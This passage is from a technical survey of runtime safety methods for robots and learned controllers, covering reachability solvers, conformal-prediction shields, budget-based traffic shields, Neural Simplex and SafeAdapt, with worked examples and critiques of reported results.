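The gap between 2 and 34 per cent comes largely from errors in the neural network, as many of its violations occurred outside the windy areas. In trials with a small real drone, all five flights succeeded with the new method, while four of five crashed with the network that assumed constant wind. The researchers simulated the wind in these trials by adding its effect to the drone's measured speed, because real fans destabilised the drone.

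### A solver fast enough for the control loop

In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026), Kevin Weekly of Mirror AI and Alexandre Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley, present a program that computes the whole tube from scratch many times a second. It runs the standard grid method on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs the same calculation on many grid points at once.

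Most of the speed comes from avoiding unnecessary work. The program combines the operations of each stage, so it does not write intermediate results to the GPU's main memory and read them back. It also rearranges a formula to use one division instead of 13, and calculates the size of the time step once instead of at every stage. For the smaller problems, the whole grid fits in the GPU's fast cache.

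The main test is a standard pursuit problem in which one vehicle tries to stay at least 5 metres from a pursuer. Its three variables describe the pursuer's relative position and heading. The table also includes a four-variable pursuit problem and a two-variable problem in which a vehicle drifts with the wind. The embedded computer is a Jetson AGX Thor, which is small enough to fit in a robot.

| Problem | Points per variable | Updates per second, workstation | Updates per second, embedded computer |
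|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, three variables | 51 | 112 | 35 |
| Pursuit, three variables | 101 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Pursuit, four variables | 31 | 61 | 19 |
| Drifting vehicle, constant wind | 200 | 147 | 54 |
| Drifting vehicle, wind varies by place | 200 | 74 | 27 |

With 41 points per variable, the embedded computer reached 66 updates a second on the three-variable problem. It drew about 31 watts in total during a longer simulation with a fleet of drones.

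A finer grid has more points and also needs shorter time steps, so doubling the resolution of the three-variable problem makes it about 11 times slower. The fast four-variable result depends on a coarse grid. In a hall 20 metres wide, 31 points would be 67 centimetres apart. With 51 points per variable, the workstation completes only 4.5 updates a second.

The new program needs less computing time for each grid point, but the number of points still grows just as fast as variables are added. The program handles at most four variables. If it could handle six, and computing time increased only in proportion to the number of points, each update would take about 16 seconds on the workstation. It would probably take longer, because the grid would no longer fit in the cache.

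### How accurate the fast tubes are

Weekly and Bayen compared their results with those of hj_reachability, a widely used Stanford program, on eight test problems. For the three-variable pursuit problem with a two-second horizon, the tubes differed by four grid cells out of about 11,200.

The four-variable tubes differed more. The new program's tube was 7.1 to 7.5 per cent smaller than Stanford's, so it classified more states as safe. Most of the gap came from how the programs treat the edge of the grid, and the rest from how strongly they smooth the solution. With the same settings for both, the tubes agreed to within 0.6 per cent, which is good evidence that the new program implements the method correctly. The comparison does not measure how far either tube is from the exact one, because both programs use the same kind of grid.

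The rates in the table are for 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. With 64-bit numbers, which have about 16, the program is 21 to 33 times slower. The lower precision did not change the tube in the problems with two or three variables, and changed at most 0.1 per cent of its cells in the problems with four. The changed cells are all next to the tube's boundary, where Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band as uncertain. A filter can allow for this uncertainty by taking over slightly before V reaches zero.

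### A wildfire fleet and the missing test

The largest demonstration is a simulation of six quadcopters fighting fires in an area 20 kilometres across while the wind changes. The program computes which places each quadcopter can reach within 10 minutes. It solves one equation for the whole fleet and labels each place with the quadcopter that can arrive first, so adding quadcopters does not add equations. The labels matched those from six separate calculations in 99.5 per cent of places.

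An update took 4 milliseconds on the workstation and about 10 on the embedded computer, and the fleet needed one every 100 milliseconds. The quadcopters put out all three fires. But this calculation assigns quadcopters to fires and does not protect them from collisions. The simulator also supplies the exact wind, so the program never has to estimate it.

The pursuit problem has a similar limitation. The vehicles' speeds and turning limits never change, so all 112 updates in a second produce the same tube. The test measures how quickly the program could respond to a change, but not whether the response would keep a robot safe. Weekly and Bayen say the most direct test would have a robot use the recomputed tube as a safety filter while the disturbance changes during its mission. They would compare it with the same robot using a tube computed in advance or a neural network. They have not yet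 run this test, and none of their experiments include a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

### When the disturbance estimate is wrong or late

As with the robot on the wet floor, repeating the calculation does not correct a wrong estimate. If the cart's safety model allows for a push of at most 0.5 metres per second squared when the true push is 1.0, every update gives the same stopping distance of 1.33 metres. The filter starts braking at that distance from the wall, but the cart needs 2 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.2 metres per second.

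A system's response time to a change is the time it takes to collect data, estimate the new bound, and compute the tube. For Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter, collecting data took 10 seconds and the other two steps took about 2 seconds together. A GPU could reduce the last step to milliseconds, but the quadcopter would still need the data, and it could collect data from near the floor only by flying there. Conformal prediction, which uses past errors to put margins around new predictions, also needs data from suitable conditions.

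Until the data are available, the system can keep a wide bound, as the train with unknown brakes does. The quadcopter's check on new measurements offers some protection if that bound is still too narrow.

Even a correct estimate of the push can arrive too late to prevent a collision. Suppose the cart is 1.5 metres from the wall when the push rises from 0.5 to 1.0, and the system learns the new bound immediately. A GPU computes the new tube in about 9 milliseconds, during which the cart moves less than 2 centimetres. But the cart is already inside the new tube and will hit the wall even if it brakes at once. To avoid the wall, it would have had to start braking at least 1.83 metres away, while the push was still weak.

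## Checking against learned predictions: simulated driving and robots under changed conditions

A GPU can recompute a robot's unsafe region in milliseconds, but engineers still have to supply the equations of motion and a bound on the disturbance. When they have neither, a shield can use a neural network's forecast of the next state, or a direct measure of risk such as the distance to the nearest car. Such a shield needs no verified model, but its guarantee depends on how accurate its forecasts or measurements are.

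### Learned functions with adjustable weights

*Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* (Kwon, Topcu and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for robots with physical properties, such as mass and friction, that vary from run to run and that no sensor measures. Across six algorithms designed for safety, a simulated robot's violations more than doubled when these properties varied, even though the algorithms received the size of each change as an input.

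The shield makes its forecasts with a function encoder, which represents the current dynamics as a weighted sum of learned functions:

predicted next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a)

Before deployment, engineers train the functions g₁ to gₖ, which are neural networks, on data from many conditions. During operation, only the weights b₁ to bₖ change. The program computes the weights that minimize the squared differences between predicted and observed states.

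Suppose two functions are enough to predict how a robot's speed changes in one step. The first equals the motor command u and the second equals −v, where v is the speed, so the predicted change is b₁u − b₂v. Two observations then determine both weights:

| Floor | Change when starting from rest (u = 1, v = 0) | Change when coasting (u = 0, v = 2) | Weights | Forecast for braking (u = −1, v = 2) |
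|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | +0.5 | −0.2 | b₁ = 0.5, b₂ = 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Wet | +0.3 | −0.1 | b₁ = 0.3, b₂ = 0.05 | −0.4 |

The shield can predict weaker braking on the wet floor before the robot has braked there, because the same weights describe starting, coasting and braking. The real functions have no such simple meaning, and the program fits the weights to many observations instead of two. The calculation is still small, because with three functions the program only has to invert a 3 × 3 matrix. The policy also receives the weights as inputs, so it can adjust its behaviour without being updated.

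On data from outside the training range, the function encoder predicted the next state about as accurately as networks that received the true physical properties. But it can only combine functions it has already learned. If a wheel falls off and the training data contain nothing similar, there may be no weights that give a good forecast.

### From past errors to a margin

Conformal prediction uses the errors of past forecasts to set a margin around the next forecast. It sorts the n past errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ as the margin, where δ is the accepted chance that the next error exceeds the margin and the brackets mean rounding up.

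Suppose a robot's last ten position forecasts were wrong by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 14 centimetres:

- For δ = 0.2, the position is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9. The margin is the ninth error, 10 centimetres.
- For δ = 0.1, the position is 9.9, rounded up to 10. The margin is 14 centimetres.
- For δ = 0.02, the position is 10.78, rounded up to 11. There is no eleventh error, so ten observations cannot support any finite margin.

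The next error is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the order, so the probability that it is no larger than the ninth is 9/11, or 82 per cent. This holds for any forecasting method and any distribution of errors.

Kwon and colleagues set δ to 0.02, which requires at least 49 past errors. Their shield collects errors for the first 100 steps of each episode and applies no margin during that time. The robot therefore has the least protection just after its physical properties have changed.

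At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. If the robot is too far from every hazard to reach one in a single step, the policy acts without further checks.
2. Otherwise the policy proposes several actions, and the function encoder predicts the next state for each.
3. The shield takes the predicted distance to the nearest hazard and subtracts the required distance and twice the margin. It counts the margin twice because the forecasts of the robot's position and the hazard's position can both be wrong.
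4. It chooses at random among the actions with the highest positive scores. If no score is positive, it takes the action with the highest score anyway.

With a predicted distance of 45 centimetres, a required distance of 20 and a margin of 10, the score is 45 − 20 − (2 × 10) = 5, so the action passes. If the errors double, the margin becomes 20 and the score falls to 45 − 20 − (2 × 20) = −15.

The shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead, because errors build up in longer forecasts. A cart that can no longer stop before a wall may still pass such a check. To prevent this, Kwon and colleagues use a training objective that also rewards actions with low expected future violations. In *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues instead look several steps ahead with a learned linear model and a control barrier function.

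### Results on Safe-Gym

Safe-Gym is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal, press a button, push an object or drive in a circle while avoiding hazards. Kwon and colleagues used two robots, called Point and Car. During training, they multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. In tests outside this range, they used factors of 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 and added two hazards to three of the four tasks. The competing algorithms received the true factors, while the shielded agent had to infer the dynamics.

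In these harder tests, agents with both the shield and the new training objective earned high reward with few violations. Two competing algorithms, CPO and Sauté, also had few violations but earned less reward. Kwon and colleagues publish this comparison only as a plot, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

They do give figures for the training range. The table compares RCPO, an algorithm that penalises violations during training, with the same algorithm plus the shield and the new objective, when the policy proposes ten actions at a time:

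| Task | Unsafe steps, RCPO | Unsafe steps, with shield | Reward, RCPO | Reward, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 2.50% | 2.29% | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Point, button | 1.69% | 1.98% | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| Point, push | 0.63% | 0.65% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Point, circle | 2.47% | 2.16% | 30.8 | 30.0 |
| Car, goal | 2.23% | 1.84% | 15.6 | 13.7 |
| Car, button | 1.89% | 1.92% | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Car, push | 0.60% | 0.86% | −0.1 | 0.2 |
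| Car, circle | 1.58% | 1.44% | 11.8 | 11.6 |

Here the method reduced unsafe steps in only four of the eight tasks, although Kwon and colleagues describe it as consistently safer. Most of the differences are no larger than the variation among the three training runs. The largest improvement came with another algorithm, PPO-Lag, whose unsafe steps in the Point robot's circle task fell from 13.4 per cent to about 2 per cent. The new training objective produced almost all of that reduction without the shield.

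The shield adds little computing time. It lengthened the computation for an episode by 5 to 45 per cent, and never by more than 1.9 seconds, which is less than 2 milliseconds a step in an episode of 1,000 steps. The robot was close enough to a hazard to need the full check in 7 to 29 per cent of steps.

### When past errors stop being representative

The 9-in-11 probability assumes that the 11 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A change in the environment breaks this assumption. If the floor gets wet and every forecast is then wrong by more than 14 centimetres, a margin of 10 centimetres fails every time.

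The shield's own interventions can also make past forecast errors a poor guide to future ones. Errors recorded while the policy drives gently are little help in estimating the next forecast's error once the shield starts to choose sharp turns. The shield also selects actions with favourable forecasts, and some forecasts are favourable only because they are wrong. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their data are not exchangeable, since the policy keeps moving the robot into new situations.

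Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe two earlier remedies. One, by Tibshirani and colleagues, gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current one. It requires accurate knowledge of how the mix of cases has changed, and it assumes that the same case still leads to the same distribution of outcomes. It might therefore suit a policy update, which sends the robot into different states, but not a wet floor, which changes what happens in those states.

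Cauchois and colleagues instead make the margin large enough for any shift up to a chosen size. For example, if no event's probability changes by more than 0.05, a margin with a 5 per cent chance of error before the shift has at most a 10 per cent chance after it. This keeps a guarantee for each forecast, but engineers have to know how large the shift could be. For a target error rate of 2 per cent, the shift would have to stay below 0.02, and a wet floor could easily cause a larger one.

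### Adjusting the margin after each error

Gibbs and Candès' own method, adaptive conformal inference, needs no limit on the shift. It replaces the fixed δ with a working level α that changes after every forecast:

new α = α + γ(δ − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A lower α gives a wider margin. With δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α by 0.0049 and a success raises it by 0.0001, so 49 successes cancel one miss.

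If α falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite, so no forecast can miss and α rises again. Gibbs and Candès' proof implies that the number of misses in T forecasts is at most δT + (α₁ + γ)/γ, where α₁ is the starting level. With a starting level of 0.02, the limit is 25 misses in 1,000 forecasts and 205 in 10,000, however the floor changes. They tested the method on stock prices, where it stayed close to its target through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

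A shield with an infinite margin rejects every action. After five misses in a row, α is −0.0045, and it takes 45 successes to bring it back to zero. During those steps, Kwon and colleagues' rule would take the highest-scoring action, with no guarantee that it is safe.

Their theorem accounts for this by limiting the long-run share of unsafe steps to δ + ε(1 − δ), where ε is the share of steps in which no action passes. With δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 6.9 per cent. The theorem assumes that each forecast has at most a 2 per cent chance of missing, which the adaptive method does not ensure. But a step can be unsafe only if the forecast misses or no action passes, so an average miss rate of 2 per cent still gives a limit of 7 per cent. The limit gives little assurance if ε is large.

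Misses can also cluster at the worst moments without changing the average. If a run of 1,000 steps has 20 misses and the robot spends 150 steps near hazards, all 20 could fall within those 150, a miss rate of 13 per cent near hazards.

A long run of good forecasts makes such a cluster more likely. After 1,000 successes in a row, α has risen from 0.02 to 0.12, which narrows the margin. If the floor then gets wet, up to 25 misses in a row can occur before the margin becomes infinite, compared with five at the start.

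A larger step size makes the method react faster but makes the margin less stable. With γ = 0.05, a single miss at α = 0.02 makes the margin infinite for about 29 steps. Gibbs and Candès' follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adapts to the size of the shift and gives bounds for shorter periods, but the bounds hold only if the chance of a miss changes smoothly with α. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how past errors enter the margin but keeps the same update rule for α, and therefore the same long-run guarantee.

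Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that the long-run guarantee also has a drawback when conditions are stable. With a perfect margin and a target miss rate of 2 per cent, 10,000 independent forecasts produce 200 misses on average, but chance typically moves the total by about 14. A method that must stay closer to 200 has to narrow the margin when chance produces too few misses and widen it when chance produces too many, even though conditions have not changed.

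Gui and colleagues find that a method can keep the total deviation within a limit and still match the step-by-step accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, if the limit grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of forecasts. Under a tighter limit, no method can do both. Their method uses the ordinary margin and overrides it only when the total deviation would otherwise exceed the limit. A shield designer can therefore have both a long-run guarantee and stable margins by accepting a looser limit on the total deviation.

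### From a budget for the run to a limit for each step

A shield can also limit a measured risk directly, without forecast margins. In a constrained MDP, every step has a cost as well as a reward, and the budget limits the expected total cost of a run, whereas the train's budget limited the probability of failure. A policy can meet the cost budget on average and still take several dangerous actions in quick succession.

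Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns the budget into a limit for each step with the Constraint Projection Safety Shield. The shield divides what is left of the budget by the number of steps left. With a budget of 10 for 1,000 steps, this gives:

| Steps taken | Cost so far | Limit for the next step |
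|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 / 1,000 = 0.010 |
| 500 | 6 | 4 / 500 = 0.008 |
| 500 | 2 | 8 / 500 = 0.016 |
| 990 | 2 | 8 / 10 = 0.8 |

If the cost of the policy's action would exceed the limit, the shield replaces it with the available action that has the lowest predicted risk. Tomashevskiy assumes that the cost estimates are right and that some action always meets the limit. Under these assumptions, the total cost can never exceed the budget.

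The last row shows a weakness of this rule. Unused budget carries forward, much as good forecasts raise α, so after 990 careful steps, a car may take 80 times as much risk in the next step as it could at the start.

The shield partly counteracts this by multiplying the limit by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is lower when traffic is dense, and also when the density is above or below its recent average. If the limit is 0.008 and a sudden stream of merging cars reduces the factor to 0.5, the limit becomes 0.004. If traffic stays at the new density, the average catches up, and the factor then depends only on the density itself.

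The cost depends mainly on the distance to other vehicles or the edge of the road, so it would not reflect that the same distance is more dangerous on a wet road. The check also considers only the cost of the present action. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking the future cost that a learned model predicts for each action, using a context that the shield infers from recent experience.

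### Collisions in simulated traffic

Tomashevskiy tested the shield on four simulated driving tasks: merging, highway driving, crossing an intersection and following a racetrack. The same trained policy drove with and without the shield, in stationary conditions and at three levels of change in traffic density and in how vehicles interact. Over all 16 combinations, the average collision rate fell from 0.0822 to 0.0069, or by 91.6 per cent. These are the averages over the four tasks:

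| Conditions | Collision rate without shield | Collision rate with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.075 | 0.0015 |
| Mild change | 0.074 | 0.0035 |
| Average change | 0.098 | 0.0126 |
| High change | 0.082 | 0.0100 |

The shield helped in all conditions, but even with it, collisions were about seven times as frequent under high change as in stationary conditions. In the merging task under high change, the shield reduced the collision rate only from 0.0254 to 0.0198.

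Some of these figures may contain errors. In the merging task, the unshielded policy's collision rates under mild and average change are 0.1231 and 0.1992, and its minimum distances to other vehicles have the same digits, 12.31 and 19.92. Its standard deviations are also identical for collision rate, proximity risk and distance, which would almost never happen with separate measurements. Tomashevskiy provides code for the experiments, but until someone repeats them, the 91.6 per cent figure is weak evidence.

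Tomashevskiy gives no reward figures, so the loss of performance is unknown. A theorem limits it to ηΔ/(1 − γ), where η is the highest chance of an intervention at any step, Δ is the largest loss of reward from one intervention, and γ is here the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. With η = 0.05, Δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1. But the proof compares the actions with and without the intervention in the same state at every step, while in traffic a single refused lane change can alter the states that follow.

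Both shields have so far worked only in simulation. Kwon, Lamp and Feng also tested a later predictive shield only in simulation, using unseen patients in a diabetes simulator (*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*). But learned models can work on real machines. In *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, Xiao, He and colleagues (2024) combined policy adaptation with control barrier functions on a radio-controlled car and report a 300 per cent higher safety rate than competing methods under disturbances the car had not encountered before.

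## When the policy itself is retrained: a rover, an artificial pancreas and grid worlds

The function encoder lets a policy respond to a wet floor without changing the policy's weights. If a system keeps learning, those weights do change, and only some safety guarantees still hold.

A small rover that drives at up to 0.8 metres per second and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared needs 0.8²/(2 × 1.6) = 0.2 metres to stop from full speed. A check that makes it brake while it still has that distance depends only on the rover and its next command, so it stays valid however often the policy changes. But a proof that the rover's neural network always steers away from obstacles in time depends on the network as well as the rover. Each learning step changes the network, so engineers have to prove the claim again.

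### Turning rejected commands into training data

A Simplex architecture, in which a trusted fallback controller takes over from the learned one, uses a check that does not depend on the policy. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, add retraining during operation. In early Simplex systems, a controller that had proposed an unsafe command stayed off until a person switched it on again. Neural Simplex uses that command to improve the policy:

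1. If a command would lead to a state from which the fallback controller could not keep the machine safe, it is "unrecoverable", and the fallback controller takes over before the machine carries it out.
2. The system stores the rejected command as a training example with a large penalty. For the rover, the penalty is 20,000 points, twice the reward for reaching the target.
3. While the fallback controller drives, the policy keeps proposing commands that the machine does not carry out. The system adds random noise to each one, simulates its effect for one step and stores the result as another example.
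4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy at every step until the policy gets control back.

Phan and colleagues found the penalty was essential when they trained policies to balance a pendulum on a cart, using two learning algorithms. When they replaced each unrecoverable command with one from the fallback controller and trained on the replacement, the finished policies proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. When they instead penalised the command and ended the run safely, the policies never proposed one. Penalties worked less well in Snake, perhaps because, unlike the pendulum penalty, they did not apply to the exact command that crosses the boundary.

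### When the policy gets control back

If the policy regained control as soon as its next command was safe, the two controllers might keep alternating. Phan and colleagues offer two stricter conditions. The system can simulate the policy for several steps and return control if it would not trigger another switch. Their pendulum and artificial pancreas use this condition with a horizon of 10 steps. The rover instead waits until it is well clear of every obstacle:

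5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.81 metres

The first term is the distance the rover covers in five steps of 0.1 seconds at top speed. The others are the required gap, the longest braking distance and an allowance for the blind spots between sensors. At full speed, the fallback controller takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, so the policy has a margin of 0.4 metres when it regains control. A badly chosen condition for switching back to the policy wastes time but does not endanger the rover, because the decision module still checks every command after the switch.

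### Results for the rover and the pancreas

The simulated rover had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. In 10,000 runs, the fallback controller took over in 456 and drove for 70,974 steps in total, or about 16 seconds in each affected run. The policy received one update per step. Phan and colleagues then tested each version of the policy without the fallback controller, from the same 1,000 starting positions, and ended a run at the first unrecoverable command:

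| Policy | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 865 |
| After 20,000 updates in operation | 79 | 872 |
| After 50,000 updates in operation | 43 | 907 |
| After about 71,000 updates in operation | 8 | 970 |
| After 3 million further updates of initial training instead | 78 | 879 |

Retraining in operation achieved more than initial training with far fewer updates, because many of its examples came from near the switching boundary, while the latter started from random positions. The obstacles never moved, so the experiment shows that the policy improved on a familiar course but doesn't test whether it can adapt to a new one. The policy still needs the fallback controller, because it issued an unrecoverable command in 8 runs out of 1,000.

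An artificial pancreas gives insulin automatically to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can push blood glucose below the safe minimum of 4 millimoles per litre. The fallback controller can switch off the pump, but it cannot take back a dose. The check therefore simulates switching off the pump after a proposed dose, and rejects the dose if glucose would still fall below the minimum.

Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained policy. The fallback controller took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When they tested each policy alone from 1,000 starting states, the original proposed an unrecoverable dose every time and the retrained one never did. The researchers do not report how long the fallback controller was in control. They list only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 runs that each led to retraining. Their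 simulated patient follows known equations with fixed parameters. If a real patient's response to insulin changed, the check could accept a dose that it should reject.

### A microgrid with a barrier certificate

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) apply Neural Simplex to a simulated microgrid (a small local power network) with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A policy trained by reinforcement learning controls the solar panels' output voltage, which must stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts.

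The controller acts every 3.2 milliseconds, so the check has to be cheap. It uses a certificate h that is positive only in states from which the fallback controller can keep the voltage safe. A command passes if

h + ḣη + ḧη²/2 + … − λ > 0

Here η is the control period, ḣ and ḧ are the first and second rates of change of h under the command, and λ is the largest possible error from cutting the series short. Suppose h is 0.5 and is falling at 100 per second. If the later terms are negligible, its predicted value after 3.2 milliseconds is 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18. With λ = 0.05, the true value is at least 0.13, so the command passes. The state must also stay within the range for which the engineers calculated λ. The certificate is a proof about the fallback controller and the grid. Engineers would therefore need a new one if they changed that controller, but not when the policy learns.

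Damare and colleagues tested whether the check intervenes too early by using a controller that steadily raised the voltage. The switch came after 127.4 steps on average, about three steps before the voltage would have left the permitted range.

The trained policy triggered no switches in 100 ordinary runs on each of three grid configurations. The researchers therefore searched for small changes to its inputs that would make it fail. From 100,000 starting states per configuration, they found 8, 6 and 5 such changes. All of them led to a voltage violation when the policy acted alone, and none did with the fallback controller in place.

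How long the fallback controller stayed in charge depended on m, the number of steps for which the policy should be able to continue without another switch:

| m | Average steps under the fallback controller per switch | Retrained policy, tested alone on the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 to 8 | Still failed on some |
| 3 | 11 to 14 | No failures |
| 4 | 16 to 19 | No failures |

Even 19 steps last only 61 milliseconds. Retraining finished on average only 0.3 milliseconds after the policy was due to regain control. With m = 2, the policy probably regained control before it had received enough updates to correct its mistake. Because the researchers tested the policy on the same inputs they had used for retraining, the results do not show how it would handle new ones.

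When Phan and colleagues retrained policies during operation, they did not use the fallback controller's commands as training examples, since a policy that imitates a weaker controller may perform worse. Damare and colleagues found that training on those commands and their observed effects worked about as well as simulating the policy's own proposals. Using the commands also avoids the need for simulation during retraining.

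### Updating the fallback controller as well

Neural Simplex relies on a correct model of the machine, so a change in the environment can invalidate both the check and the fallback controller. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) uses the latest sensor readings to update the fallback controller's model each time that controller takes over, then computes a new control rule from the updated model. The safety proof requires a known limit on the model's remaining error. A separate program estimates this error during operation and adds corrective commands if it exceeds the limit.

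The policy learns from its own experience and from the fallback controller's rescues. The closer the machine is to its safety limits, the more rescues the system includes in each batch of training examples. In one setting, two examples in a batch of five are rescues when the danger indicator is 0.4, and all five are when it reaches 1.

Mao and colleagues compared several methods on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross rough ground with unexpected ice. With Neural Simplex, the robot reached two of four waypoints and then had a collision. With the new method, it reached all four in 45 seconds, compared with 56 seconds using the fallback controller alone. They list one result per method, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often each would succeed. They also trained a real robot for 20 episodes of 15 seconds each. It then walked safely in a demonstration with the fallback controller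 switched off. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) describes a related design that aims to keep a machine safe at every stage of learning, even if the policy never becomes reliable.

### SafeAdapt and the Rashomon set

A fallback controller can keep a machine safe while the policy underneath gets worse. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, in *SAFEADAPT* (April 2026), restrict the policy updates instead, so that the policy stays safe on its original task without any check during operation:

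1. Engineers label every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state, such as a step into a hole.
2. A program lists every state that has at least one such action, together with the actions that are safe there. This list is the demonstration data.
3. The program searches for the largest box of network weights, centred on the original ones, in which every network chooses a safe action in every listed state. Anisimov and colleagues call this box a Rashomon set.
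4. The policy learns a new task. After each update, the program moves any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

Suppose a network has only two weights. One is its score for stepping right, onto firm ice, which is 2, and the other is its score for stepping down, into a hole, which is 1. The agent takes the action with the higher score. If each weight may move by up to 0.4, the score for "right" is at least 1.6 and the score for "down" is at most 1.4, so every network in the box steps right. If an update raises the score for "down" to 1.7, the program reduces it to 1.4.

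In a real network, each score depends on many weights, so the program replaces every weight with its permitted range and calculates the range of possible outputs layer by layer. It then requires the safe actions in each listed state to have a combined probability above M/(1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. With M = 2, the threshold is 2/3. If two safe actions have a combined probability above 2/3, at least one has a probability above 1/3, while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3, so the most probable action is safe.

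### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. In Poisoned Apple, it collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. The new task in each case has the holes or apples in different places. Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted learning and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a regularisation method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task. A large enough reward can outweigh EWC's penalty, but it cannot move a weight out of SafeAdapt's box. These are averages over ten training runs:

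| Environment and method | Dangerous states with a safe choice, old task | Safe runs, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

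In Poisoned Apple, the other two methods produced unsafe choices only in states that the agents did not reach during the tests. SafeAdapt preserved safety there, but its reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unrestricted learning.

The box can also exclude useful policies. In the two-weight example, scores of 3 and 2 lie outside the box, although they lead to the same safe step as 2 and 1. On an 8 × 8 version of Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt's average reward on the new task was 0.88, compared with 1.00 for the other methods. The theorem does not guarantee that the box contains any policy that can complete the new task.

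Anisimov and colleagues do not report how long certification took. Most of the work comes before the new learning starts, and each update then only requires checking every weight against its limits. But the program has to list all the dangerous states, which restricts the method to finite problems. The calculated output ranges also get looser in deeper networks, so the box of allowed weights may become too small to be useful. The guarantee applies only to an agent that always takes its most probable action. An agent that explores by choosing at random can step into a hole even on the old map.

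### Safe on the old task, unsafe in the new environment

SafeAdapt's certificate depends on the labels for the old environment. Suppose the robot's junction is dry when engineers label "right" as unsafe there, so every policy in the box goes left. If a spill then makes "left" more dangerous than "right", every policy in the box still goes left, and further learning cannot correct this.

The experiments made this conflict easier to avoid. The Frozen Lake agent receives the number of its current task as an input, and the Poisoned Apple agent sees where the apples are, so one network can behave differently on the old and new maps. A robot that cannot sense the spill lacks this information. SafeAdapt also does not stop an agent from falling into the new holes while it learns where they are. To prevent these falls, engineers would have to label the new environment and compute another box, or add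 a shield with an up-to-date safety model.

### Verifying the network again after each update

Engineers can also let the network learn freely and check each new version before using it. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) did this with a network that predicts human movement, not with a reinforcement learning policy. After each update, a program checked that the predicted speeds and accelerations stayed within set limits.

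Like other verification programs, this one splits the range of inputs into many small regions and checks each one. A full check took 11.55 seconds on average, and reusing the previous split reduced that to 3.9 seconds. The program then replaced each weight with a small range, much as SafeAdapt does, and verified all the networks within those ranges together. Later updates that stayed within the ranges needed no new proof, which brought the average down to 0.43 seconds. It fell to 0.12 seconds when only the last layer was learning and the program also reused its results for the unchanged layers.

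When the weights leave the verified range, the program computes a new range around them, whereas SafeAdapt pushes them back. Learning can therefore continue in any direction that passes the check. If a check finds a violation, the system has to stop and repair the network. The fast method confirmed the property for only about 93 per cent of the inputs, leaving the rest without a guarantee.

| Approach | Before deployment or retraining | At every control step | At every policy update | Guarantee |
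|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter actions (Neural Simplex) | Verify the fallback controller | Predict the next state | No new safety proof | The machine stays in states from which the fallback controller can keep it safe, if the model is correct |
| Restrict updates (SafeAdapt) | Certify a box of weights | None | Move weights back into the box | The policy's most probable action is safe in every listed state of the old task |
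| Verify again (Wei and Liu) | Verify the first network | None, if the inputs to be covered stay the same | Check the verified ranges or compute a new proof | The network's outputs stay within limits for all inputs that pass |

A robot that learns overnight can wait several minutes for a new proof, but the microgrid's policy can't because it is used again within milliseconds of its last update. Verifying the outputs again shows that the machine is safe over many steps only if engineers have also proved that outputs within the verified limits keep it safe in its current environment.

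### Monitoring the learning process

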